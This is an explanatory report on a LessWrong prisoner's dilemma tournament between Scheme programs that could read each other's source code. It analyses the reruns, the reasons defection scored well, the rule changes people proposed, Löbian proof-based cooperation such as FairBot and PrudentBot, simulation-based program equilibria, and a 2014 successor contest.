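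*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the existential risk research centre CSER, makes the same point about an argument that nobody can show an advanced AI system to be safe. Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and engineers regularly prove properties of particular ones, including an operating system. In another online discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a commenter noted that in languages such as Idris and Coq, a program that passes the automatic checks is certain to finish.

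skepsci had the better of the argument as far as the tournament was concerned. Most entries were short, and the 10-second limit meant that none could run forever. An entrant who wanted cooperation also had every reason to write code that was easy to analyse, which is the exception Kennaway allowed. The theorem does not explain why U trusted DefectBots.

solipsist asked whether a second tournament should use a language that allowed only "primitive recursive" functions, which always finish running. This would have made programs easier to analyse, but skepsci thought it a bad idea because no program in such a language can run every other program written in it, so entrants would have had to give up simulation.

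## Why the scores came out as they did

### The 100 reruns

After Mennen announced the results, selbram, who wrote entry K, ran the same 21 programs through another 100 tournaments to see how the scores would look "without the variance". selbram's post, collected in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies*, links to the testing code and the raw results for each pairing. The tournaments took a day to run. Quinn's S slept for nine seconds in 17 games of every tournament, which took up more than four hours of that day if the games ran one after another.

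Caspar Oesterheld later tried to rerun the contest but at first could not get the code to work, perhaps because Racket had changed. Oesterheld eventually succeeded but did not remember how. selbram's averages are therefore still the best evidence of how good the programs were, though several entries used timers and might behave differently on a faster or slower computer.

| Entry | Official place | Place in reruns | Change in points |
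|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn (S) | joint 7th | 1st | +4.08 |
| selbram (K) | joint 4th | 2nd | +2.15 |
| Margaret Sy (Q) | 1st | 3rd | −4.05 |
| BloodyShrimp (N) | joint 4th | 4th | +0.37 |
| So8res (R) | joint 7th | 5th | −0.07 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT (C) | 3rd | 6th | −3.52 |
| rpglover64 (A) | 2nd | 7th | −5.97 |
| itaibn (G) | joint 4th | 12th | −5.58 |

In the reruns, no program averaged as much as Sy's winning total of 39. The scores of the three random programs and G, which was probably random too, fell the most. Together these four lost 19 points, while the other 17 programs gained 21. Part of this was a direct transfer, because each time a random program defects instead of cooperating, it gains 1 point and its opponent loses 2. The total for all the programs barely changed, from 617 points in the official run to an average of 619 in the reruns, so they cooperated about as often in both.

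Luck still affects the averages. If a program's total varies by about 3 points from run to run, its average over 100 runs is accurate to within roughly 0.3 points. So Quinn's lead of 0.93 over selbram is probably real, but Sy's lead of 0.58 over BloodyShrimp could easily be chance.

### What a single run rewarded

The coin-flipping programs' totals varied with their opponents' moves as well as their own tosses. Any opponent that decided by simulating a coin-flipper once added either 2 points or nothing to that coin-flipper's total, with equal probability. With seven opponents whose moves were that uncertain, the standard deviation rises from about 2.2 points to about 3.5. Quinn's program made the same moves every time, so its total varied mainly because it met random opponents, with a standard deviation of a little under 2 points.

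When only first place counts, a program whose scores vary more can have a better chance of winning. In a rough bell-curve calculation, a program that averages 32 with a standard deviation of 3.5 has about a 4.3% chance of reaching 38 in one run. With a standard deviation of 2, the chance is about 0.1%, and even raising the average to 34 increases it to only 2.3%. The more variable program also has more very bad runs, but finishing last is no worse than finishing second.

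Oesterheld discusses this effect in the article for the Cooperative AI Foundation and notes that it also appears in forecasting competitions. Forecasters competing for rank have a reason to submit predictions they don't quite believe, usually to make their scores more variable.

### What defection cost

Luck explains why Sy beat Quinn, but not why programs that mostly defected beat programs that cooperated, a pattern that held up over 100 reruns. Under the scoring formula, the average number of opponents that cooperated with a program equals half the difference between its average score and its average number of defections.

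The following figures were calculated for this report from selbram's averages. They assume that K always defected, as it did in the official run, and that the random programs defected at the rates their authors chose. The last column counts only cooperation from the 14 entries not in the table, because the seven in the table did not respond to one another.

| Program | Defections per run | Mean score | Cooperations received | From the 14 others |
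|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBots (average of three) | 0 | 26.09 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| Coin-flippers (average of two) | 10 | 32.26 | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Sy's program | 16 | 34.95 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| selbram's K | 20 | 36.15 | 8.1 | 3.9 |

Bots that defected more received less cooperation, but they lost fewer points from this than they gained by defecting. K received about 5 fewer cooperations than a CooperateBot and so lost 10 points, but it gained 20 points from its own defections.

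That comparison slightly understates the penalty, since K played against three CooperateBots and each CooperateBot played against only two. Among the 14 other programs, the difference was six. HonoreDB's T cooperated with K but would not have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, so for a DefectBot the difference may have been as large as seven. An entrant who submitted a DefectBot instead of a CooperateBot would have lost 12 to 14 points and gained 20, for a net gain of 6 to 8.

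To score as well by always cooperating as by always defecting, a program would have needed 10 of its 20 opponents to cooperate only if it did. Six of each CooperateBot's opponents ignored what it did, so those 10 would have had to come from the other 14.

The random programs gained a little from being unpredictable, beyond what they gained by defecting some of the time. If the 14 other programs had responded in strict proportion to a program's rate of defection, a coin-flipper would have received 6.9 cooperations from them. It received 7.4, which is worth about 1 extra point per run. Sy's program gained slightly less. Correcting for K's success against T raises both estimates to between 2 and 2.5 points at most. The misleading simulations that selbram blamed for the random programs' success therefore had a real but fairly minor effect. The coin-flippers averaged about 6 points more than the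 CooperateBots, mostly by defecting in half their games against opponents that often failed to respond.

Quinn's S did better than any of these programs because it cooperated selectively. It defected 17 times and received (37.08 − 17) / 2, or about 10.0, cooperations. Judging by the results for Sy's program and K, a program that defected at random in 17 games out of 20 would have received about 9.1 on average. Compared with K, S gave up 3 points by cooperating with the three CooperateBots but received nearly two more cooperations, worth 3.9 points, which accounts for its entire lead of 0.93. These calculations assume that S made the same 17 defections in every rerun, which fits participants' descriptions of its code.

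### The explanations at the time

Zvi gave the fullest explanation in the discussion under *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The problem was very hard, so most people submitted something simple. The few who made a serious attempt assumed that others had worked equally hard, and tried to outwit one another instead of playing well against simple programs. They then lost more points to programming errors. Zvi thought that anyone who had foreseen this could "win easily" with a program that defected against opponents that ignored its code and played against the rest in a way that was hard to exploit, probably with some randomness.

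The reruns partly support this. K defected against every simple program and averaged 36.15. Turning one mutual defection into mutual cooperation would have gained it a point and tied it with Quinn. But K only tied for fourth in the official run, so "easily" was too strong for a contest with this much luck.

BloodyShrimp found Zvi's summary "pretty accurate" but disagreed with parts of it. According to BloodyShrimp, serious entrants had expected some simple programs but misjudged how many there would be, and some had deliberately passed up points against simple programs to trick more complicated ones. Quinn's average supports this last point. S gained slightly more from cooperating with CooperateBots than it gave up, even though cooperating with them looks like neglect.

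BloodyShrimp also doubted that bugs had mattered much outside nshepperd's P, but they also affected HonoreDB's cut-down T. Six or seven programs effectively rewarded cooperation, and ten were needed. Fixing P and T could have added at most two. Some other programs, such as caa's O, ran correctly but had badly chosen rules.

Several people blamed the difficulty of the programming. One commenter suggested that entrants had lacked time more than ideas. BloodyShrimp noticed that many entries had closing brackets on their own lines, which experienced Lisp programmers avoid, and took this as a sign that few entrants had written much Lisp before. Sniffnoy, fractalman and Illano never got their more complex ideas working in Scheme. A year later, another reader wrote that they had started an entry and given up.

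The language probably made the field simpler, but it would have changed the main result only if it had kept out quite a few good programs. Each additional program that cooperated only with cooperators would have raised the number rewarding cooperation by one, and the number needed for unconditional cooperation to break even by one half. Starting from six or seven out of 20, the field would have needed six to eight more such programs to reach that point. Fewer people than that described unfinished plans, though others may have given up without mentioning it.

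A different complaint was that the prize rewarded rank instead of points. In the announcement thread, a participant gave an example with four programs, A, B, C and D:

- In one tournament, A and B cooperate with each other, and every other game ends in mutual defection. A and B get 4 points each and share first place, while C and D get 3.
- In another, every game ends in mutual cooperation except the one between A and D, who both defect. A now gets 5 points, more than before, but shares last place with D, because B and C get 6.

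Somebody objected that A had fallen behind only because the games among the other three had changed, and A could not control those. The participant then gave a case in which A raised its own total but also gave a rival enough points to win. Another reader recalled a game from a fisheries class that was meant to teach sustainability. About five teams ran fishing fleets, and only the winner received extra credit, which was one point. The fish were extinct halfway through the game.

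The prize for rank helps explain the random entries and Quinn's nine-second delay, but not why defection scored well, because K and the CooperateBots are compared on points rather than rank. An entrant who cared only about points and knew what the field would look like would still have defected in most games.

Oesterheld recalled in the 2026 AXRP interview with Daniel Filan that many entrants had relied on searching for particular words, that the winning program had contained the right words and defected anyway, and that the whole thing had been "a little bit kind of nonsense". Sy's winning program did not work that way, and participants' accounts describe more simulation than searching. Oesterheld may have been thinking of K's game against U. The remark is fair about U, but the results as a whole were less arbitrary, because the two programs with the highest averages earned them by defecting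 in a field where defection scored well.

### What the proposed changes would have fixed

The most popular suggestion was to play each match several times. Sniffnoy added that programs should not see the results of earlier runs, since otherwise the contest would become a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By reducing the effect of luck, repetition would remove most of the reason to submit an erratic program. Ten runs would have taken between two and three hours, rather than selbram's full day, and reduced the typical error in a program's average to about 1 point. That would have been enough to separate Quinn from the coin-flippers, though not from selbram. More runs would not have helped cooperators, whose low scores were not due to luck.

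Adding a few simple programs and announcing them in advance would have dealt with the misjudgement that Zvi and BloodyShrimp described. Sniffnoy suggested a random program in addition to the CooperateBot and DefectBot that others wanted. Entrants would then have known that testing for randomness had some use. However, adding programs that played the same way against everyone would have slightly reduced the benefit of cooperating, because an unconditional cooperator would have needed one more responsive opponent for every two such programs.

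To make code easier to analyze, solipsist proposed allowing only a short list of libraries and disqualifying programs that relied on tricks with the language instead of on the prisoner's dilemma. BloodyShrimp wanted to keep Scheme but reduce it to one way of setting variables and one kind of loop. solipsist liked that idea but leaned towards a restricted version of Python because Scheme had put off so many people. Another participant would have accepted entries in pseudocode, an informal outline of a program. That would work for programs that only run their opponent on simple inputs, but Decius, who had a flowchart and no code, admitted that it is hard to describe a detailed analysis of source code that way.

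These changes address the difficulty of writing a good entry, so they could have brought in more programs that rewarded cooperation. Banning threads and timing, which solipsist also wanted, would have left programs unable to protect themselves from an opponent that never finishes. A participant had raised this objection before the contest, and thought that treating a failure to finish as a defection would not solve the problem because it would make programs harder to analyze.

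nshepperd asked for something more modest, a published "test harness". This would be the exact code that Mennen would use to run the programs against each other, so that entrants could try out their programs under the real conditions. Mennen apologised for P's trouble with `eval` and explained that the tests made before the contest had not been sophisticated enough to catch it. A harness would have been cheap and would probably have saved P, and perhaps more of T. It would have done nothing about badly chosen rules.

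Only one proposal would have directly reduced the number of easy victims. Several people wanted a tournament with many generations, like the one in prase's 2011 contest, in which successful programs multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Judging by the reruns, U, skepsci's D, LEmma's M and the three CooperateBots would have declined first in Mennen's field. The exploiters depended on some of these programs. K averaged 1.81 points per game in the reruns, but would have averaged only 1.60 without the CooperateBots. By comparison, two MimicBots that cooperate get 2 points each from every game they play together.

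Even so, MimicBots might not have taken over. So8res's R and Billy's F both averaged less than K, so they would have lost ground to it at first, and too few of them might have been left to benefit once the weak programs had gone. Zvi expected the winner to be any program that defected against random opponents, provided it survived the early generations. The totals aren't enough to settle this, but someone could work it out from selbram's results for each pairing.

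Others wanted to enter new programs against the old ones, which would have given entrants an at least partly known field to prepare for. The person who first suggested this thought that after a few rounds people "might beat random", or might develop "all sorts of signaling quirks". SilasBarta proposed a tournament of tournament designs and asked whether anybody knew a good way to design it.

Mennen was "kind of disappointed with the results" and did not expect a second contest with a similar structure to go better. Mennen would run another only if the rules made it easier to submit effective programs, and thought the suggestions so far ranged from "probably not helpful" to "difficult to implement".

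## How the tournament compares with Löbian theory

While entrants were writing their programs, other LessWrong users were discussing a theoretical solution to the same problem. LaVictoire and colleagues had worked out how programs could cooperate by searching for mathematical proofs about what the opponent will do, without simulating each other or comparing source code. Nobody entered such a program, although one entrant, nshepperd, started from the same idea.

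### Löb's theorem and FairBot

FairBot, the simplest proof-searching program, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers. These axioms can also be used to prove facts about programs, because any source code can be written as a number.

FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates too, so no opponent can exploit it if everything PA proves is true.

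It is much harder to work out what two FairBots do against each other, because each one's move depends on a search for a proof about the other. It would be equally consistent for both searches to succeed, making both programs cooperate, or for both to fail. Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished 2012 draft that both succeed. The argument uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, which is why people call this kind of cooperation "Löbian".

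Let □φ stand for the statement "PA can prove φ", and let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA does prove φ. Löb's theorem is then:

**If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.**

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove that φ would be true if it were provable, then PA can prove φ. PA can therefore prove "if φ is provable, then φ is true" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because PA seems like it should be able to prove this for any statement, even a false one. For example, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that PA is free of contradictions, and PA could do that only if it could also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

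The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does:

1. Let S be the sentence "If PA can prove S, then φ."
2. Suppose PA can prove S. PA can then also prove that it can prove S, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Putting the two together, PA can prove φ.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is provable, then φ is provable".
4. By assumption, PA also proves "if φ is provable, then φ". It therefore proves "if S is provable, then φ".
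5. That is the sentence S, so PA has now proved S. It follows that PA can prove φ.

For two identical FairBots, let φ be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If PA can prove φ, FairBot's search will succeed and it will cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can prove this implication from FairBot's code, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

LaVictoire and colleagues also give a version that does not require the two programs to be the same. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1".

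1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. So PA proves that if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each, so PA proves that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

The argument depends only on what each program does with the result of its search, so the two programs can have different code, even in different programming languages. They can also use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough to carry out the argument. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, contrasts this with a CliqueBot, which cooperates only if its opponent's code matches its own exactly.

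The argument also avoids the infinite regress that occurs when two simple MimicBots simulate each other. A simulation has to reproduce the opponent's entire run, including any simulation inside it, but a proof can establish how a run ends without following every step.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a proof that two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. Under Mennen's scoring, each FairBot gets 2 points. If one player switches to a program that defects against FairBot, the remaining FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so the new program gets 1.

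The result depends on what the programs try to prove. Caspar Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that the same logic would apply if "cooperate" and "defect" were swapped. Two programs that defected if they proved that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise, would both find that proof and defect. Filan compared this to choosing which self-fulfilling prophecy to set up.

### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, since nothing is easier to prove than that CooperateBot will cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues considered this a waste of points and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds proofs of two statements:

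- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3 points instead of 2. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, and, like FairBot, it cannot be exploited.

The second proof needs PA+1, a slightly stronger system that adds to PA the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA cannot rule out such a proof, because an inconsistent PA would prove everything. PA+1 can, so it can prove that FairBot defects.

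LaVictoire and colleagues expected some readers to see kindness towards CooperateBot as a virtue. They replied with the example of a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't, so it formally counts as a CooperateBot. Few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. The argument is reasonable for viruses, but in a tournament, other programs may reward a program for how it treats CooperateBot.

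In the conversation with Filan, Oesterheld called PrudentBot's second test "hacky". A player's decision to defect should depend on whether the opponent would still cooperate, but the test shows only how the opponent treats DefectBot, a different program. Filan suggested that a program could first look for a proof of "if I defect, the opponent will cooperate", and defect if it found one. Oesterheld thought this was more principled but suspected that two such programs might not cooperate, because neither could prove that the other's first search would fail.

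There is a reason to use a third program in the test, though. In the longer version of the same paper, Barasz and colleagues studied "modal agents", whose moves depend only on what can be proved about the opponent's moves against them and against simpler programs. They showed that a modal agent that never considers how its opponent treats a third program can achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot only if it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

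### Why nobody entered a proof searcher

Before the contest, one participant asked whether a program could use the Löbian approach or would run out of time. Another replied that the program would have to include a theorem prover, a large piece of software, which would need to prove theorems about itself and about the opponent's prover. They therefore called the approach "not your best bet in this tournament".

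FairBot as defined above can't be run as an ordinary program, because no program can determine for every statement whether PA proves it, so the search might never end. An actual entry would have had to stop searching at some maximum proof length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that two such programs still find their proofs and cooperate if their limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Duclaux and colleagues recently proved a version of this result with weaker assumptions about how long it takes PA to verify its own proofs.

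The tournament's 10-second time limit makes it hard to search far enough for a proof. The most basic search tries every possible text in order of length and checks whether it is a valid proof. With an alphabet of 30 symbols and a billion checks per second, it would cover every text of up to six characters and less than half of those with seven. A practical theorem prover would search much more efficiently, but it would also be a longer and more complicated program, so an opponent would find it harder to prove anything about it.

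The other entries would also have been hard for a prover to analyze. To prove how a Scheme program behaves, a prover needs a precise description of everything the program uses, which in this tournament included threads, clocks, random numbers and eval.

Two of LaVictoire's co-authors, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, had already written a simulator for modal agents. The participant who advised against a theorem prover suggested that LaVictoire use the simulator for another tournament, and somebody seconded the proposal. The simulator could not have run Mennen's entries, because it required each agent to be a logical formula rather than a Scheme program.

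This restriction makes it possible to work out the moves without searching for proofs. The method works out the moves level by level, starting from 0. At each level, "PA can prove X" counts as true if X is true at every lower level, so every such claim counts as true at level 0, which has no levels below it. "PA+1 can prove X" works the same way but ignores level 0. After a few levels the moves stop changing, and these are the moves the agents actually make.

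| Level | FairBot's move against FairBot | FairBot's move against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move against CooperateBot | PrudentBot's move against PrudentBot | Same, if both tests used PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | D | C | C | D |
| 2 | C | D | D | C | D |
| 3 and above | C | D | D | C | D |

The last column shows why PrudentBot needs PA+1. Like FairBot, PrudentBot defects against DefectBot from level 1 on, but not at level 0. If the second test used PA, it would include level 0 and fail, so two PrudentBots would defect against each other.

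### The nearest attempt: nshepperd's P

nshepperd described P as "a sort-of variation of PrudentBot". In the original plan, P cooperated if its opponent met two conditions. The opponent had to cooperate with P if P cooperated, and it had to defect against DefectBot.

P's second condition is the same as PrudentBot's. Its first is weaker because it is conditional, whereas PrudentBot requires a proof that the opponent will in fact cooperate. P also altered and ran its opponent's code instead of searching for proofs.

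Nine years later, Critch, Dennis and Russell published a proof-based program with a condition like P's first one. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, it cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Two copies can cooperate without Löb's theorem because both halves of the implication are then the same statement, and any statement implies itself.

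nshepperd dropped the second condition to keep the cooperation of JusticeBots, and regretted it once three CooperateBots turned up. Keeping it would have earned P an extra point from each of them, but it would also have cost P a point for every game in which mutual cooperation turned into mutual defection, so three such games would have cancelled the gain.

The tournament was not a fair test of P, because P's substitute for eval did not work like the original. Racket's eval can take a second input, a "namespace", which defines the names in the code. Programs could also call eval with the code alone and still use the standard commands. nshepperd had not realised that the substitute needed to supply the standard namespace in that case, so P crashed whenever it simulated a program that called eval this way.

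P therefore failed against the MimicBots it was designed for. It finished with 25 points, and in the reruns it averaged only about half a point more than the CooperateBots.

### FairBot and PrudentBot against ranked MimicBots

nshepperd had designed P partly to win the cooperation of So8res's ranked MimicBots, and after the contest pointed out that PrudentBot could not do this. Each rank copies the opponent's move against the rank below, down to CooperateBot at rank 0, so how a proof searcher treats CooperateBot determines what happens at every higher rank.

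FairBot cooperates with the rank 0 MimicBot because it finds a proof that rank 0 cooperates. The rank 1 MimicBot copies FairBot's move against rank 0, so it cooperates with FairBot. PA can prove this by verifying FairBot's proof about rank 0, so FairBot also cooperates with rank 1. Each higher rank copies FairBot's move against the rank below it, so by induction FairBot and MimicBot cooperate at every rank.

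PrudentBot defects against rank 0. Rank 1 copies that defection, so PrudentBot can't find a proof that rank 1 cooperates, and it defects against rank 1 too. Rank 2 copies that defection in turn, and the pattern continues, so every rank above 0 ends in mutual defection with PrudentBot.

| Opponent | Points for FairBot | Points for PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 (CooperateBot) | 2 | 3 |
| Rank 1 (JusticeBot) | 2 | 1 |
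| Any higher rank | 2 | 1 |

Compared with FairBot, PrudentBot gains 1 point for each CooperateBot in the field and loses 1 for each ranked MimicBot. Mennen's field had three CooperateBots, one probable JusticeBot (B), and two entries that seem to have been ranked MimicBots or close relatives of them (F and R). If B, F and R all followed the plain designs, PrudentBot would have lost 1 point against each, cancelling its gains from the CooperateBots.

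In the 2026 conversation with Filan, Oesterheld gave a similar argument for cooperating with CooperateBot. Suppose a player picks a program at random from a list that starts with CooperateBot and JusticeBot, where each later program checks how its opponent treats the one before it. An opponent who meets CooperateBot might be tempted to defect, but the same decision would also determine what happens in a simulation run by a program further down the list. So8res's plan for MimicBots with random ranks worked in much the same way but left out the lowest ranks.

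Filan objected that people in real contests do submit thoughtless programs, and that a good entry should exploit them. Oesterheld agreed that this holds for tournaments, and guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs entered would do nothing useful. More caution would be needed against a program written by someone who had published on program equilibrium.

### What ideal versions would have scored

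Six entries played the same way regardless of their opponent: the three CooperateBots (H, I and J), the two coin-flippers (A and C) and Sy's Q. One can therefore calculate what an ideal proof searcher would have scored against them on average.

The original theory covers only deterministic agents, so random programs require a small extension. The natural way to extend it is to have FairBot and PrudentBot defect against a random program, since nobody can prove that it will cooperate. Each then gets 3 points when the random program cooperates and 1 when it defects, for an average of 2 points against a coin-flipper and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 against Q.

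| Program | Against Q | Against A and C | Against H, I and J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 1.4 | 4 | 9 | 14.4 |
| DefectBot | 1.4 | 4 | 9 | 14.4 |
| FairBot | 1.4 | 4 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Perfect MimicBot | 1.2 | 3 | 6 | 10.2 |
| CooperateBot | 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |

PrudentBot's 14.4 points are the most any program could expect from these six games. MimicBot does worse than FairBot because it sometimes cooperates with a random program.

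The rest of the field is harder to judge. If an ideal PrudentBot had replaced one of the other 15 entries, and its remaining 14 games had all ended in mutual cooperation or mutual defection, it would have needed mutual cooperation in nine of them to match Quinn's average of 37.08 in the reruns. An ideal FairBot would have needed it in 12. Only six or seven programs in the tournament effectively rewarded cooperation, and some of them would have defected against PrudentBot because it defects against CooperateBots. However, entries such as U chose their move by looking for particular words, so a proof searcher's total would have depended partly on the names of its functions. Such entries might have cooperated with it while it defected against them.

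Such a result would not contradict the theory, which does not guarantee a high score. A program that cannot be exploited gets at least 20 points over 20 games, but so does DefectBot. FairBot and PrudentBot can also get 2 points from each game against a program like themselves, whoever wrote it. But neither guarantee helps much when hardly any opponent can give or recognise a proof.

No program could have been the best choice against every opponent, as So8res had argued before the contest. For example, defecting was the best reply to both H and B, but B cooperated only with programs that would cooperate with a CooperateBot such as H. Barasz and colleagues looked for a useful sense in which one modal agent could be optimal and found several obstacles to the natural definitions.

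Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but asked in the same interview, "what programs can one really prove things about?" Filan took the proofs as a model of players who have good reasons, not necessarily strict proofs, for their beliefs about each other. Oesterheld similarly saw them as something of a metaphor. A tournament of Scheme programs was a poor test of that idea because its entrants would have needed actual proofs.

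### Proofs for solipsist's MimicBot

solipsist's MimicBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent, did later get a theory of its own. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, studied the same design. The article came out online in 2018, and later papers usually date it to 2019. Jessica Taylor had also described a close relative, called NicerBot, that consults an idealised oracle about the opponent's probability of cooperating instead of running its code.

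Oesterheld proved that two of these programs form a program equilibrium and cooperate, provided that ε is not too large. The later *Note* gives each player 3 points for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. Always defecting against the program then earns 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε on average, which is no more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation as long as ε is at most 2/3. Under Mennen's scoring, the limit is 1/2.

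The article also explains why the design works by comparing it to Tit-for-Tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The MimicBot's unconditional cooperation corresponds to the first round, and the simulation corresponds to the previous round. In effect, the program simulates a repeated game before making its one real move.

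Oesterheld used this comparison to turn other strategies into programs, both for the prisoner's dilemma and for other two-player games. The strategy must depend only on the opponent's last move. The program inherits some of the strategy's properties, including how far an opponent can exploit it. For example, Tit-for-Tat loses a little to a constant defector because it cooperates in the first round, and the MimicBot loses a little because it sometimes cooperates without running a simulation.

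The *Note* shows that this program also cooperates with FairBot, even though one runs code and the other searches for proofs. The argument has three steps:

1. If PA can prove that the MimicBot cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates, by its definition.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the MimicBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if the MimicBot's cooperation is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem it is provable, and both programs cooperate.

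To make this work for a random program, Oesterheld treats the program as a deterministic one that receives an endless string of random zeros and ones as an extra input. With ε = 1/4, for example, the MimicBot cooperates outright if the first two digits are both zero. A proof in PA then needs to cover only two cases, strings that start with two zeros and strings that don't.

PrudentBot needs a small change before it can cooperate with solipsist's MimicBot. With ε at 0.01, the MimicBot cooperates with DefectBot 1% of the time, so there is no proof that it always defects. A PrudentBot that requires such a proof would defect against the MimicBot and earn an average of 1.02 points in Mennen's scoring instead of 2. Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a chosen probability, which here can be set as high as 99%. With that change, FairBot,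 PrudentBot, the MimicBot and the program from Critch, Dennis and Russell all cooperate with one another, and any two of them form an equilibrium.

The program by solipsist shows PrudentBot only its own code, so the result does not depend on how PrudentBot treats CooperateBot. Ranked MimicBots lack this advantage because their moves depend on that treatment.

### More than one simulation

solipsist's design has limits of its own. Filan found its long chains of simulations wasteful compared with FairBot, for which the work lies in finding one proof. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could notice that the two programs were merely calling each other, and skip straight to the answer.

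A more serious difficulty is that each copy can safely start only one simulation. If a program in a three-player game simulated both of its opponents, each copy would start an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. With ε at 0.01, that is 1.98, so the tenth level would have more than 900 simulations on average, and the number would keep growing. The same problem affects strategies that depend on both players' past moves, such as repeating one's last move if the opponent cooperated and switching otherwise.

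*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* solves this by giving every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program checks the first number. If it is below ε, the program answers without running a simulation. Otherwise, the program removes that number and passes the rest of the list to every program it simulates. If ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004, every branch of the calculation stops at the third number. Oesterheld told Filan that programs with somewhat different values of ε still finish, but no longer match a repeated game exactly.

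Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to use its own, so its simulations may not match the others'. Suppose one of three players occasionally cheats, and the other two can punish it only by acting together. One of the two may see the player cheat in a simulation while the other sees everyone cooperate, and the first then punishes alone in the real game. This is one reason programs with only private random numbers can't sustain every outcome that programs with a shared list can.

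*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* also gives a practical reason for preferring simulation to proof. It may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, but a simulator only needs to be able to run it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post that builds on both approaches, gives a more personal reason for choosing simulation: proving how an arbitrary program behaves was "certainly out of my skill set". Most entrants in Mennen's tournament probably lacked that skill too.

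## Later tournaments that changed the rules

### The 2014 tournament

A year after Mennen's contest, a LessWrong user called tetronian2 organised a successor. Its programs played matches of 100 turns instead of a single game, and they could run their opponents' code but not read it. A program could test what its opponent would do after any hypothetical history of moves, such as 99 turns of mutual cooperation. tetronian2 chose the language Haskell to make it easy to restrict what entries could do, and offered to turn plain descriptions into code for people who didn't know Haskell.

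On each turn, mutual cooperation gave both players 3 points and mutual defection gave both 1. A lone defector got 5 and its opponent 0. Two programs that cooperated throughout a 100-turn match got 300 points each.

Everyone knew that matches lasted 100 turns, which normally undermines cooperation. A program that plays Tit-for-Tat but defects on the last turn beats plain Tit-for-Tat by 302 to 297. If both players expect a defection on turn 100, they have no reason to cooperate on turn 99, and the same reasoning runs back to the first turn. Simulation offers a way out, as one commenter showed with a simple program:

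1. If either player has ever defected, defect.
2. On turn 98, run the opponent to see whether it would defect on turn 99 or 100 if both players cooperated until then. If it would, or if the simulation takes too long, defect.
3. Otherwise, cooperate.

An opponent that defects on turn 98 or earlier gains 2 points immediately but loses at least 4 afterwards. If an opponent plans to defect on turn 99 or 100, the program punishes it in advance, so the best reply is to cooperate for all 100 turns. Two copies of the program also avoid an infinite regress, because they run simulations only on turn 98 and the simulated copy is always on a later turn.

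Eleven bots played, and CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied for first place. According to tetronian2, they succeeded because they simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. CheeseBot defected if its opponent had defected on the previous turn or failed to defect against a DefectBot. Otherwise it simulated how the opponent would respond on later turns if CheeseBot defected now, and cooperated if the opponent would punish the defection.

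DavidMonRoBot relied less on foresight than this explanation suggests. Its author, philh, said that it first checked whether the opponent ran simulations, by running the opponent for a limited time against a program designed to time out. If the opponent seemed to be a simulator, DavidMonRoBot played Tit-for-Tat. It looked a few turns ahead only against the three other opponents. philh thought that Tit-for-Tat would have done about as well.

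### A thousand eliminations

In each tournament, every bot played every other bot, the lower-scoring half dropped out, and the survivors played again until one bot remained or the leaders tied. tetronian2 ran 1,000 such tournaments and ranked the bots by how often they came first.

| Tournaments | Result |
|---|---|
| 963 | CheeseBot, DavidMonRoBot and VeryOpportunisticFarseerBot tied |
| 32 | TatForTit won alone |
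| 5 | CheeseBot and DavidMonRoBot tied |

In the three-way ties, the finalists cooperated with one another on every turn and got 600 points each from their two matches.

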